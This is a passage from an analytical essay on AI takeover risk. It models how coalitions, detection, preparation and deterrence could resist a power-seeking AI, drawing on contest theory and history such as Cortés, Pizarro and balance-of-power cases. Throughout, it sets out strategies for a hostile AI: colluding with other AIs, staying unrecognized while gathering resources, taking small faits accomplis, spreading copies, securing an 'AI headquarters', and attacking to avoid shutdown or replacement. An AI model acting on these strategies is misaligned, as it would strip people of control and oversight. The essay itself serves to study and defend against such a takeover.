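Under the weakest-link rule, no firm gains by being better protected than the least motivated member, so all the firms match that member's level of protection. Adding a poorly motivated member therefore raises the AI's chance of success from 71 to 91 percent and cuts its spending from $20 million to $8 million. The other firms could prevent this by paying for the new member's security or by disconnecting it.

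A best-shot defense gives the AI no easy target, but the defenders may rely on a member with less at stake. If the firm with a stake of 60 spends $14 million on the search for flaws, the firm with a stake of 100 does better to rely on that search than to take it over. The AI then wins 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the firm with the larger stake did the search.

The students in Sheremeta's experiment behaved much as the theory predicts in both cases. In the best-shot contests, the members with less at stake contributed only 28 percent of the time. In the weakest-link contests, there was almost no free-riding, but poor coordination kept the lowest effort in a group to an average of 4.8, when 7.5 would have been best for the group.

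Even a fully united alliance is at a disadvantage if it has to hold every point. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a single defender who must win on all fronts against an attacker who needs to win on only one. In the model, a defender with enough fronts expects to gain nothing and sometimes surrenders without any effort. The next table applies the formulas from *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) to a defender with a stake of 300 and an attacker with a stake of 100.

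| Fronts | Attacker's total spending | Chance that the defender surrenders | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 28 | 0% | 44% |
| 4 | 32 | 0% | 68% |
| 10 | 12 | 67% | 88% |
| 20 | 6 | 84% | 94% |

The attacker spends more as the number of fronts grows from one to four, because the defender still contests them all. With more than four, the defender often gives up, so the attacker spends less and is more likely to win. This is the discouragement effect again, caused here by the number of fronts rather than the size of the attack.

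In this model, the attacker spreads its effort evenly across identical fronts. In another version, where the stronger side on each front always wins, the attacker attacks at most one front, chosen at random. When Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play both versions with four targets, attackers usually struck at most one target, even when the theory predicted attacks on all four. A real attacker that could see which defender was weakest would have even more reason to concentrate on it.

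### Do states balance against a rising power?

According to balance-of-power theory, states that fear domination by a leading power will arm or form alliances against it. Standard examples include the European coalitions that fought Louis XIV and Napoleon. If the theory is right, a power-seeking AI would face more opponents as it grew, and its costs would rise even if each opponent's effort stayed the same.

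European states have united against some dominant powers but not others. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that great powers systematically allied against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not against weaker leading land powers, or against sea powers, even when these were about as dominant in the wider world. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, cover the last five centuries and find that opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller when power at sea was more concentrated, and that states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers mostly want access to markets, while land powers want their neighbors' territory.

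By this reasoning, an AI that seized land or factories would probably provoke a coalition against it, but one that grew rich by selling useful services might attract allies instead, even if it was following the patient strategy Karnofsky described.

Even the European coalitions were slow and unreliable. France's enemies needed more than twenty years, from 1792 to 1815, to defeat it for good. In that time Austria, Prussia and Russia each made peace with Napoleon and fought or planned campaigns on his side. Some historians conclude that states facing an overwhelming threat are as likely to hide or join the stronger side as to resist.

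Outside modern Europe, balancing has a worse record. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) drew on eight new case studies covering more than 2,000 years, including the ancient Near East, Greece and Rome, India, China, and the Americas before and after European contact. It found no general tendency towards balance, and one power often came to dominate. The other states of ancient China repeatedly allied against Qin, but Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals, then conquered those states. In the Mediterranean, several Greek states asked Rome for help against the kings of Macedon and Syria, which helped Rome grow into a greater threat than either.

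Wohlforth and colleagues attribute these failures partly to free-riding and partly to uncertainty about which state was the real danger. States were also slow to copy the reforms that had made a rival strong, because the reforms threatened their own elites. When conquerors were held back, the reason was often the difficulty of governing what they had taken, a burden like that of the garrisons discussed earlier. The eight cases aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the probability that balancing fails, but they show that it has failed many times among states with strong reasons to want it to succeed.

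### Once the leader is too far ahead

Wohlforth has also argued, partly in work with Stephen Brooks, that states stop balancing against the leading power once it is strong enough, because no realistic coalition could match it and any state that tried to start one would risk punishment. The argument was meant to explain why no alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War.

A simple example shows why the incentive to join weakens. Suppose a leading AI holds 40 percent of the world's usable resources, everyone else holds 60 percent, and decisiveness is 2. If parties with half of that 60 percent resist, the AI wins 64 percent of the time. If the other half joins them, its chance falls to 31 percent. If the AI instead holds 70 percent, it wins 96 percent of the time when half of the rest resist and 84 percent when they all do. Adding the second half of the coalition lowers the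 AI's chance by 33 percentage points in the first case but only 11 in the second, so a hesitant state has much less reason to risk joining in the second case.

The American case is weak evidence for this threshold, because the other great powers may have felt little need to ally against a country that is an ocean away and hasn't tried to conquer them. But Levy and Thompson's finding that the most dominant sea powers faced the smallest coalitions also suggests one. If there is such a threshold, the number of an AI's opponents would grow as it became a visible threat and then shrink as it became unbeatable. Opposition would hinder it most somewhere between those two points, so it would have a strong reason to pass through that stage quickly or without being recognized as a threat.

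### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

An attacker can do better by recruiting some of its opponents than by only keeping them apart. *Contests between Two Groups for a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik, 2023) models groups in which some members would lose from their own side's victory and can work for the other side. Suppose a defender values keeping control of a territory at 100 and an invader values taking it at 50. The invader would spend 11 and win one time in three. Now add a faction inside the territory that would be 80 worse off if the defender kept control. In equilibrium, the faction does all the fighting against the defender, the invader spends nothing, and the invader's side wins 44 percent of the time.

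During the Spanish conquest of Mexico, some local people sided with the invaders against a rival. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, in a region where the Aztec Empire ruled millions of people. The independent state of Tlaxcala, which had fought the Aztecs for decades, first attacked the Spaniards and then joined them. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. The survivors fled to Tlaxcala, which could have killed them but sheltered them. Cortés besieged the capital in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, and the city fell within three months.

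Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar, and many of Huáscar's supporters welcomed the Spaniards, as did several peoples the Incas had conquered. In 1536 a large Inca army besieged Cusco for months, but the fewer than two hundred Spaniards there survived with the help of local allies. The last independent Inca state held out until 1572.

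AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that these conquests are precedents for an AI takeover. The conquistadors had better weapons and more experience of such campaigns than their opponents, but they were vastly outnumbered and knew little about the countries they invaded. On this view, an AI could take over with a moderate advantage and enough political skill to turn people against each other, even if it weren't stronger than humanity combined.

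One objection is that the Spanish conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of its people, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. An epidemic probably also killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to the Inca civil war. Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, partly answers this objection, because the Portuguese had no such advantage in Asia. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 with help from a local privateer, and Malacca in 1511 with roughly 1,200 men. But these were ports, and the Portuguese never tried to rule the Indian interior, so the case is better evidence that a small force can seize valuable points than that it can subdue an empire.

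A more serious problem is hindsight, since Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their land for another three centuries. A list of successes can prove that such a conquest is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is, so an AI with one chance would have to consider the failures too.

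The allies were also less foolish than they look in hindsight. The Tlaxcalans couldn't know that Spain would send thousands more people. They saw a small band of fighters who could help them against an old enemy, and Spain did grant them privileges after the conquest. A government today might accept an AI's help against a rival for similar reasons.

### Which side would other AI systems take?

Other AI systems may be the defenders with the best chance of keeping up with a hostile AI. Some would have no goals of their own in the conflict and would serve whoever controlled them, so which side they helped would depend on whether the attacker could take them over. Systems with their own goals would have a choice, and people who write about AI takeover disagree about what they would choose.

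Some expect hostile AI systems to collude. Even systems from different companies might all have goals their designers didn't intend. They could then overthrow humanity together and divide what they gained. They would probably find a way to communicate, and people could hardly offer them as much as they could take. People might also be unable to tell which system was lying, or whether a technical plan one of them proposed would leave humans in charge. According to this view, separate AI systems in the police and armed forces are useful but can't be relied on, because a more capable AI would have more opportunities to coordinate with them.

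Their critics ask why an AI would rather conspire with other AIs than make a deal with people. A single defector could report the whole plot. For example, if ten systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the plot would stay secret only 35 percent of the time. People can also make more credible promises, because they have courts and contracts they want to preserve. A conspirator has already shown it will lie and break the law, and revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. An AI that values each additional unit of resources much less than the last might also prefer a modest but secure payment to a gamble on ruling the world, and a few people could fund that payment without waiting for all of humanity to agree.

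The reply is that people may not make such offers even if the offers would work, because they have neglected many other ways to reduce the risk. A few individuals can give an AI money, but they can't guarantee it legal rights, which a later government could revoke. The conspirators might not need to trust each other's promises if each could keep enough power to defend its share after the takeover. That might not be easy, though. In the models Garfinkel and Skaperdas survey, the members of a winning group then fight over the prize, and the resources spent managing that conflict limit how large a group is worth forming.

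The 35 percent figure also depends heavily on the systems making their decisions independently. Ten copies of one model would probably all reach the same decision, so the chance that a plot stayed secret would be close to 90 percent. Systems from different companies would provide more protection than copies, but less than fully independent systems if the companies used similar data and methods.

An AI could also stay out of the conflict. If it would do fairly well whoever won, it would have little stake in the outcome, like the firms that leave others to defend the zinc. It might sell its services to both sides or wait to see which was winning. Thompson argues that competition between AI systems can restrain them, but that requires people to be able to switch systems. A neutral AI is almost as useful to an attacker as an ally in the early stages, when the attacker most needs nobody to report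 it.

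## Can defenders detect and reach a hostile AI in time?

Defenders don't hinder a power-seeking AI until they start resisting it. If nobody recognizes the AI as hostile, it can acquire resources on the same terms as anyone else, however strong the alliance that would otherwise oppose it.

Suppose an AI needs 100 factories for a goal that people would oppose if they knew of it. While nobody objects, it can buy each factory for $1 billion. Once people realize what it is doing, they stop selling and start guarding the remaining factories. The first guarded factory costs the AI $2 billion, the next $3 billion, and so on.

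| Factories acquired before recognition | Cost of the last factory ($ billion) | Cost of all 100 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81 | 3,340 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,375 |
| 80 | 21 | 310 |
| 95 | 6 | 115 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

Each further factory costs the AI the same amount until the defenders recognize the threat, and then the cost climbs steeply. The defenders are equally determined in every row of the table, but if they notice at the 80th factory instead of the 50th, the AI's total cost falls by more than three quarters. The table assumes that the defenders can't take back what the AI already has.

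### When is it worth responding?

Defenders rarely know for certain that an AI is hostile. Suppose they put the probability at p, would lose L in a takeover, and would have to give up C for a response that is sure to prevent it. They lose C even if the AI turns out to be harmless, so responding makes sense only when p × L is greater than C. If L is 100, a response with a C of 1 is worthwhile once p exceeds 1 percent, and one with a C of 40 only once p exceeds 40 percent. The point at which defenders start making a takeover harder for the AI therefore depends on how much they must give up to respond, as well as on the evidence that it is hostile.

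Defenders may also see the damage without knowing who caused it. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack. RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week later in game time. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for shaping an international response. RAND scripted the week's delay, so it isn't an estimate of how long real investigators would need. But in a week, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into about eleven networks like Zero Energy, one after another, at its median speed there, and many copies could break into far more.

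Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at planning far ahead on its own, getting into real-world systems, hiding its actions from its supervisors and preventing them from switching it off. The Zero Energy results, published later, show rapid progress in getting into systems, but Irregular's tests found almost no progress in evading detection.

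### Gains too small to fight over

Even an attacker in full view can avoid a response if each of its gains harms the defenders less than a response would. A fait accompli is a gain that one side takes before the other can prevent it, leaving the other to accept the loss or fight to reverse it. *Salami Tactics* (2021) describes how states use a series of limited faits accomplis to expand their influence without starting a major war. In a passage that the website Athenarium quotes, the economist Thomas Schelling compared the method to the way a child gets around its parents' order not to go in the water. The child sits with its feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no step seems different enough from the last to punish.

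Suppose an AI takes 100 steps that each do the defenders 1 unit of harm, and a response that would stop the series does them 5 units. If the defenders always assume that the current step is the last, they never respond, and they suffer 100 units in total. But if they see more than a 4 percent chance that the other 99 steps will follow, they do better to respond to the first. Small steps therefore work best against defenders who misjudge where the steps are leading, or who would each have to bear the burden of a response that mostly benefits others.

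States have gained far more territory by fait accompli than by threats. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 successful land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat made a state hand over territory, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*. Altman's later book covers 175 attempted conquests up to 2024. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Even so, miscalculated land grabs have set off many of the wars since 1945.

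In roughly a third of territorial faits accomplis, the state that loses land doesn't immediately try to retake it, usually because the land isn't vital. States that do try mostly succeed, because the other side expected an easy conquest and tends to give up when it proves difficult. This is encouraging where defenders can reverse an AI's gains, for instance by canceling a contract or retaking a building, but less so if the AI copies itself or steals a weapon design, because defenders may be unable to undo either.

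Schelling's answer to small steps was to draw lines that are hard to blur. In *The Art of Commitment*, a 1966 book chapter, he argued that the United States has to defend California partly because, if it gave up California, nobody would believe a promise to stop the same invader at the Mississippi. Deterrence elsewhere depends on giving other places some of California's status. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* compare such a threat to a tripwire, which one side sets up and the other decides whether to cross.

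By this reasoning, a rule that no AI may copy itself to another company's computers would deter better than a rule against AI having too much influence, because people could agree on when an AI had copied itself. But defenders also have to act when an AI breaks the rule. Schelling noted that the United States had some commitment to prevent things like the Berlin Wall, did nothing when it went up, and lost credibility as a result.

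### Influence gained without a fight

An AI might never need to cross such a line. Barnett, for example, expects that most AIs would do better by getting rich lawfully than by attempting a takeover. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that people could lose control of society without any AI attacking them, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

People influence the economy, culture and the state by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need them. A government that relies on its people for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably content. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over more work and more decisions. If human work produces 60 percent of a country's output, a general strike stops most of the economy, but if it produces 5 percent, a strike is little more than a nuisance. Each employer or ministry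 that replaces people with AI may be acting sensibly and legally. There is no attack to resist, so the defenders' willingness to fight does not make it harder for AI to gain power.

One reply is that institutions would notice influence on this scale and react long before people lost all control. Institutions did react to Standard Oil, but they took about thirty years to break it up. The company controlled some 90 percent of American oil refining by about 1880, Congress passed an antitrust law in 1890, and the Supreme Court ordered the breakup in 1911. Courts and ministries that ran largely on AI would be in a weaker position, because those institutions didn't depend on Standard Oil to tell them what to do. The history of sea powers is also discouraging, since states rarely formed alliances against leading powers that grew through trade.

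The cost of responding, C, would also rise as society came to depend on AI. Suppose people value the control they stand to lose at 100. Early on, limiting AI's role might cost only 5, but few people would be convinced of the danger. Later, when everyone could see it, removing AI from hospitals, banks and power grids might cost 120, so people would rationally accept the loss of control. Even if they watched the whole process, there might never be a time when they both recognized the danger and had good reason to stop it. The reply is therefore most convincing if institutions act on early and uncertain evidence, as they sometimes do with new drugs.

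### Hundreds of millions of copies

Recognizing a hostile AI helps only if defenders can then act against it. In a 2022 essay on how AI could defeat humanity, Karnofsky argues that there might be too many copies to stop. He assumes that the AI systems are hostile and willing to cooperate with one another, and asks only whether they would win. He also assumes that each can do whatever a person working remotely can do, with no superhuman abilities, and that the first such system appears around 2036.

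The argument depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and a copy needs 10^14 operations per second. Running a copy for a year then takes about 3 × 10^21 operations, so the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies, based on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more computers, until there were billions of copies.

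The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power because it reasoned at length before acting, there would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million. Karnofsky notes that a date later than 2036 would increase the numbers, so an earlier date would presumably reduce them.

Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the AI systems' servers, which would probably be concentrated in a few places. The systems would therefore need a place safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters", where they could gather money, allies and military equipment. A well-defended headquarters might deter attack as some small countries do. Until they had one, the systems would mostly behave well, like a discontented population that avoids hopeless uprisings and rebels when it has a real chance of winning. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but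 doubts that people would act on them in time.

This part of the argument is less certain than the number of copies. It requires the AI systems to establish their headquarters before opposition from defenders starts making their task harder, and to cooperate without any of them exposing the plan. Until they succeed, hundreds of millions of copies could be no safer than one, since they would all run on computers that people own.

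### Who would keep the power on?

Even a secure headquarters would need electricity, spare parts and new chips. People currently supply all of these, which gives them some protection against an AI that might otherwise want to kill them. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes a study from May 2025 that examined whether AI could cause human extinction. The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove it wrong with three scenarios:

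- **Nuclear war:** they found no plausible way for it to kill everyone, even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world.
- **Engineered pandemics:** they couldn't rule out extinction, but an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive.
- **Deliberate global heating:** they concluded that industrial production of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, if an AI could organize it and keep it hidden.

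In any of these scenarios, the AI would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems, be able to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep operating without human support. It would fail if defenders denied it any one of these. Operating without human support would be especially hard with today's technology. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND study's judgment that, if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down.

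How long an AI could keep running without people depends on what fails first. If 5 percent of its chips broke each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have about half of them after 13 years. But power grids need constant attention, and an AI without electricity would stop once its backup supplies ran out. It could therefore go a decade without new chips and still depend on the people who run power stations. Capable robots could end that dependence, so it protects people only while such robots are scarce.

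It also protects them better against being killed than against losing control. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of its population. An AI that gained control this way could keep the power stations staffed and take its time over its other goals.

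The 0.01 percent figure is a poor guide to what a takeover would require, because it leaves out the soldiers who died in the days before the surrender, and because other countries fought on after far greater losses. The objection is still sound, because occupied populations, including the French, have often kept essential services running for their conquerors. Workers at power stations could refuse to serve an AI only if they knew they were serving one.

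### Stopping an AI that has already spread

If an AI had copied itself around the world, defenders would have to reach it in many countries at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. The second is to shut down the global internet. The third is to release specialized AI tools that would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete it.

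| Response | Expected effect on the AI | Damage to the defenders | How planning could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses | Very uncertain, since buildings shield much of the equipment inside | Ruined power grids and communications, and perhaps nuclear retaliation | Agreement with other nuclear powers would make retaliation less likely |
| Internet shutdown | Could slow its spread and coordination, but wouldn't remove existing copies | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure | Essential services could prepare to work offline, and foreign operators could agree to take part |
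| AI tools | Possibly the most effective, but still speculative | The tools might themselves get out of control | Researchers would have time to develop and test them |

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would be strong only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake these for the start of a nuclear war. Nobody can find out how much damage the pulses would do to real electronics without setting one off.

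No single organization can turn off the internet. It has many redundant connections, and most of the companies that would have to cooperate are probably outside the United States. Shutting it down would also deprive people of a tool they need to coordinate the rest of their response.

AI tools would do less collateral damage, but they may need a lot of independence to keep up with a rogue AI, which would make them harder to control. One important advantage is that their operators could give them whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have only the computing power it could seize. If strength depends mainly on computing power, that advantage also weakens Karnofsky's argument, because defenders could run more copies than the attacker.

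Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention therefore matters most. The paper excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, as well as attempts to deter the AI or bargain with it. Its conclusion about existing tools therefore applies to a late stage of a takeover. An AI still confined to a few data centers would be much easier to reach.

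### Defenses that hurt their users

A threat deters an attacker only if the attacker expects the defenders to carry it out, and defenders may not carry out a threat that would hurt them badly. Vermeer similarly argues that using electromagnetic pulses would make sense only if they harmed the AI's plans more than people's ability to survive and keep fighting. If the AI kept running on shielded machines, the defenders would have crippled themselves without stopping it.

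The earlier rule can include the risk that a response fails. If a response works with probability s, it is worthwhile when p × s × L is greater than C. In the next table, the costs are invented and L is 100.

| Response | Cost (C) | Chance that it works (s) | Worthwhile when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last resort with massive side effects | 60 | 40% | Never |
| Unprepared shutdown | 40 | 50% | 80% |
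| Prepared shutdown | 5 | 80% | 6% |

An AI that knew these figures could ignore the threat of the last resort, because using it would leave the defenders worse off even if they were certain of a takeover. The unprepared shutdown would also pose little threat while people were still arguing about the AI's intentions. Preparation makes the response less damaging to defenders and more likely to work, so they can use it on much weaker evidence, and the AI's losses start to mount earlier.

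Preparation also limits what the AI could take openly. If defenders are certain that it is hostile, it can still take anything worth less than C/s to them without being shut down. This threshold is 80 for the unprepared shutdown and about 6 for the prepared one.

The harm done by shutting down an AI also depends on where it runs. Schelling mentioned an argument that the Soviet Union might prefer to keep its missiles near its cities, so that an enemy couldn't destroy them without killing huge numbers of civilians. An AI that shares a data center with hospital and payment systems has similar protection, even if nobody intended it. Governments could reduce that protection by requiring essential services to have backups elsewhere, or by keeping the most capable AI systems in separate buildings that people could switch off without much harm.

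Governments could also commit in advance, for instance with a law that requires data centers to disconnect an AI under specified conditions. Schelling argued that commitments are useful because they are hard to get out of quickly. But that also makes false alarms more damaging, so automatic responses are sensible only when they do little damage themselves. With the figures above, triggering the unprepared shutdown by mistake would do 40 percent as much damage as a takeover, compared with 5 percent for the prepared one.

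Several RAND reports recommend some form of preparation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers emergency planning. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open however AI develops, partly by making the systems around AI more resilient. Another RAND paper, discussed in the forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, expresses optimism that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligent AI.

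Some of these safeguards would work before anyone recognized the attacker. If staff can run a power station by hand, an intruder in its computers can't easily use it to blackmail a city, whether the intruder is an AI, a criminal or a foreign state. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra got through the software protections every time, which is a reason not to rely on them alone. Manual controls and physical switches are harder to attack remotely, but someone has to install them and train people to use them while the danger is still in doubt.

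## How much resistance would make a rational AI hold back?

Defenders can deter a power-seeking AI without being able to defeat it if they can make attacking a worse choice for it than complying. How much resistance that takes depends on what the AI would gain by winning, what it would have if it complied, and how it weighs risk.

### The price of safety from shutdown

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates how much reward an AI would give up to escape human control. The AI earns a reward r in every period that it runs, and after each period people shut it down for good with probability p. (Here p is not the chance of a successful attack.) The AI values a reward one period away only γ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

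An AI that complies gets r now, an expected γ(1 − p)r in the next period, and so on, which adds up to r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). It can instead attack, which means giving up this period's reward and paying a one-time cost C. After that nobody can shut it down, so its future rewards are worth γr/(1 − γ). Attacking is the better choice if C is below

C* = γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, safety from shutdown is worth 99r and compliance 50.25r, so the AI would give up as much as 48.75r to attack. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, it would give up only about 3.7r. If both are 0.5, C* is negative, and the AI wouldn't attack even if it met no resistance, because it cares so little about the future that securing it is worth less than one period's reward.

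These figures are hard to reconcile with another of Saklakov's claims, that a misaligned AI with almost any goal has a positive incentive to take control eventually. The claim relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which implies that most goals give an agent some reason to avoid shutdown. But that reason can be too weak to make taking control worthwhile, as it is whenever C exceeds C*.

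Saklakov also considers how people would respond. If both sides know that an attack wouldn't leave the AI worse off, people do best to shut it down before it can act, so peace is stable only if the AI would lose by attacking.

Resistance doesn't affect this calculation. Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds and that C is fixed, so the AI faces the same choice no matter how many guards and security engineers it would have to overcome.

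### Resistance also lowers the odds

The following extension, which is an illustration and not part of Saklakov's paper, adds resistance. Set r to 1 and let the attacker's chance of success be A/(A + D), the ratio form with a decisiveness of 1. Success is worth 99 to the AI, failure is worth 0 because people shut it down, and each unit of effort costs it 1. Its expected gain from attacking is

99 × A/(A + D) − A

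The best attack uses A = √(99D) − D, which gives an expected gain of (√99 − √D)². Compliance is worth 50.25, so the AI holds back once √D exceeds √99 − √50.25 ≈ 2.86, which means D exceeds about 8.2.

If the AI needs a tenth as many resources to fight, the threshold rises tenfold, to about 82. If it needs a thousandth as many, the threshold is about 8,200.

The threshold of 8.2 is much lower than Saklakov's 48.75 because resistance creates a risk of failure as well as increasing the effort the AI needs. With D at 8.2, the AI's best attack would take 20.3 units of effort and succeed 71 percent of the time. The 29 percent chance of failure adds an expected loss of 28.5 units, bringing the total to 48.75. An AI that is sure to win only has to weigh its effort against the prize.

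How much of the deterrence comes from the risk of failure depends on the decisiveness of the contest:

| Decisiveness (m) | Resistance that deters the AI | Effort the AI would need at that point | Its chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 11.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 8.2 | 20.3 | 71% |
| 2 | 14.5 | 30.2 | 81% |
| 5 | 25 | 40 | 91% |
| The larger effort always wins | 48.75 | 48.75 | 100% |

In the last row, the AI can guarantee a win by spending slightly more than the defenders. Resistance then works exactly like a fixed cost, and the threshold is the same as Saklakov's. The more luck matters, the less resistance it takes to deter the AI.

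The AI also has to know about the resistance. If D were 20 but the AI believed it was 2, it would attack with 12 units of effort and fail 62 percent of the time. Even if the defenders won, they would have fought an attack they could have prevented by showing their strength.

An AI that holds back may also just be waiting. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if the AI could expect better odds or a lower cost later. If D is 10, attacking now is worth 46 and complying forever is worth 50. But if the AI expects fighting to cost a tenth as much after 20 periods, complying until then and attacking if it is still running is worth about 70. To keep deterring it, defenders would have to raise D from 10 to more than 82 in those 20 periods.

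### What the AI would give up by attacking

In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sorts an AI's reasons for and against seeking power into four kinds. "Satisfaction" is how good its best harmless option is, and "ambition" is how much it values the power it would gain. "Inhibition" is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, and "failure aversion" is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of success. She weighs how much she likes her job, what the money would be worth to her on the run, how she feels about lying and stealing, and what would happen if the police caught her.

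In the illustration so far, satisfaction is 50.25, ambition is 99, and the AI has no inhibitions. If it disliked the necessary lying and violence as much as losing 20 units of reward, the resistance needed to deter it would fall from 8.2 to 2.5. If it had no such inhibition but considered a failed attack 50 units worse than an ordinary shutdown, the resistance needed would be 4.8.

The AI's patience and its prospects under human control matter much more. If success is worth S to the AI and compliance is worth K, the AI holds back once the defenders' resistance, D, exceeds (√S − √K)².

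| Change to the example | Worth of success (S) | Worth of compliance (K) | Resistance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 50 | 8.2 |
| Less patient AI (γ = 0.95) | 19 | 17 | 0.07 |
| More patient AI (γ = 0.999) | 999 | 91 | 487 |
| Chance of shutdown 0.1% per period | 99 | 91 | 0.17 |
| Chance of shutdown 50% per period | 99 | 2 | 73 |
| Takeover multiplies the AI's reward by ten | 990 | 50 | 594 |

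At γ = 0.9, the AI would comply even if nobody resisted. An impatient AI may also lack the time to use what it seizes. Carlsmith's example is an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task, so hacking into extra computers would be pointless.

The rows on shutdown show that making the AI's position less secure can backfire. If people are likely to shut down an AI whether or not it attacks, it has little to lose by attacking, and defenders need far more resistance to hold it back. This could easily apply to an AI that its developer is about to replace. Replacement by a successor with different goals is as bad for the old AI as shutdown, though it might not mind a successor that would pursue the same goal. Suspicion could also make an attack more likely, since people who fear one are more likely to shut the AI down. Saklakov acknowledges that the AI's incentive to attack would rise if it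 expected to be shut down soon, but holds that incentive fixed in the model.

In Saklakov's model, the AI earns the same reward after a takeover as before and gains only safety. The last row of the table drops this assumption, since an AI that controlled the world's factories could presumably do much more for its goal. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that any given loss people can inflict on an AI matters less to it as it becomes more capable, because the loss shrinks relative to what the AI can produce. Losing a billion dollars' worth of equipment would be a disaster for an AI that could produce two billion dollars' worth, but a nuisance for one that could produce a trillion. The effect is strongest if the AI's goals are insatiable, by which Mohseni means that as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable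 to it relative to their value to people. Mohseni assumes the AI has such goals, and this assumption gets some support from arguments that nearly any open-ended goal benefits from more resources.

People also disagree about how much compliance would be worth to a misaligned AI. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, puts it very close to zero, because the AI's values would hardly overlap with ours. If it were exactly zero, deterring the AI would take a resistance of 99. Barnett expects an AI to do so well lawfully that even an easy takeover might not be rational. If compliance were worth 90 to the AI, a resistance of 0.2 would deter it.

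Barnett's point can hold even if the defenders are weak, but only if the AI expects to get nearly as much from compliance as from takeover. That is hard to believe of an AI with insatiable goals unless it expects to be very rich.

### Risk aversion and limited goals

So far the AI has been indifferent to risk. An AI of this kind with an even chance of taking over the universe would give up the attempt only in return for more than half of the universe. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. They recommend a utility function that approaches an upper limit of 1 as the AI's wealth, w, increases:

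u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

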